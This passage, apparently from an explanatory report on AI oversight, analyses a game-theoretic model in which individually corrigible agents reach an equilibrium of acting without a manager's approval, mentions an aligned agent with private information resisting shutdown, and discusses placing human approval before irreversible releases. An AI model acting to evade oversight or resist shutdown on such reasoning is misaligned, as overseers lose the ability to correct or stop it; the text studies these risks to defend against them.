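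In the multi-agent version of the model, all agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs. They all receive the same payoff but may disagree about what it will be. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others are switched off.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. A group of agents is defined as corrigible if "everyone waits" is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every Nash equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off. The definition excludes equilibria in which agents choose at random.

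In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either campaign. If an agent acts, it launches its campaign in a way the manager cannot stop. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second 60%, so the joint payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other agent's to lose 0.48. With σ and β again equal to 1, both agents are individually corrigible because 0.48 is below 0.5.

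The table shows what the two agents expect, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48). But if agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers acting (0.41) to waiting (0.39), and agent 2 then prefers acting (0.10) to waiting (0.03). The only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking, although each expects a better result if both wait. An agent that waits lets the manager run the other campaign alone, which the agent expects to lose money.

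A promise to wait would not solve this, because agent 1 would still gain 0.02 by breaking it. Communication could help in other cases. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrated the idea with two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each side gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria, so neither side would gain by breaking an agreement to wait.

The problem disappears when the joint payoff is the sum of the separate payoffs. Agent 2's action then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so it cannot change agent 1's choice. This holds for any number of agents. But a small departure from a simple sum can bring the problem back. For example, if running both actions adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action will expect it to add 0.55 when the other agent acts. This is above the limit of 0.5, so the agent no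 longer waits.

The problem also does not arise when the actions have value only in combination. The bug fix is roughly like this, because an edit does nothing until somebody releases it. Workers that compete for a shared budget are closer to the advertising example.

Agrawal and colleagues studied ideal decision-makers, not language models, and their model leaves out hierarchy. An orchestrator could coordinate its workers to wait, or it could be the agent that expects a person to decide badly. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), other research has shown that private information can lead even a single aligned agent to resist shutdown. An orchestrator would have such information if it had read reports that its overseer had not seen.

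The failure can occur only if agents can act without approval. An overseer can guard against it by having the publishing service refuse any release that a person has not signed, so that the releaser cannot publish first and ask later.

### Where a person should approve

Human approval is most useful just before an action that nobody can undo. Meta recommends it when an agent needs all three properties in the Rule of Two. Cao and colleagues put checkpoints at uncertain decisions in drug discovery, where choosing the wrong protein early can waste hours of computation. In the bug fix, the best place for approval is between the final test and the release. The person approving it should see the user's original request, the exact change to the program and any new network connections, because the orchestrator's summary may leave out the problem.

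Requiring human approval at every step quickly becomes impractical. If 50 workers each make 12 requests and a careful review takes two minutes, one person needs 20 hours to review them all. A single agent doing the same amount of work might make as many requests, but they would arrive one at a time, whereas a team's requests can arrive together and each worker waiting for approval may delay others.

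People under that pressure may stop reading. Meta warns that users may confirm warnings blindly, and says that approval is poorly suited to some background jobs. Hurried reviews could also make agents less willing to defer to people. In the off-switch game, doubling β from 1 to 2 halves the range in which an agent with σ = 1 defers, from ±0.5 to ±0.25. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a related model, in which an agent learns what a person wants by working with them. That agent can stop being corrigible if human feedback has a cost or if the person is not fully rational.

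The software team asked for its fix in the evening. If the approval request arrives at three in the morning, the person on call may approve it while half asleep. The agents could instead finish the edit and the tests overnight and leave the release for the first person at work to approve, which would delay it by a few hours.
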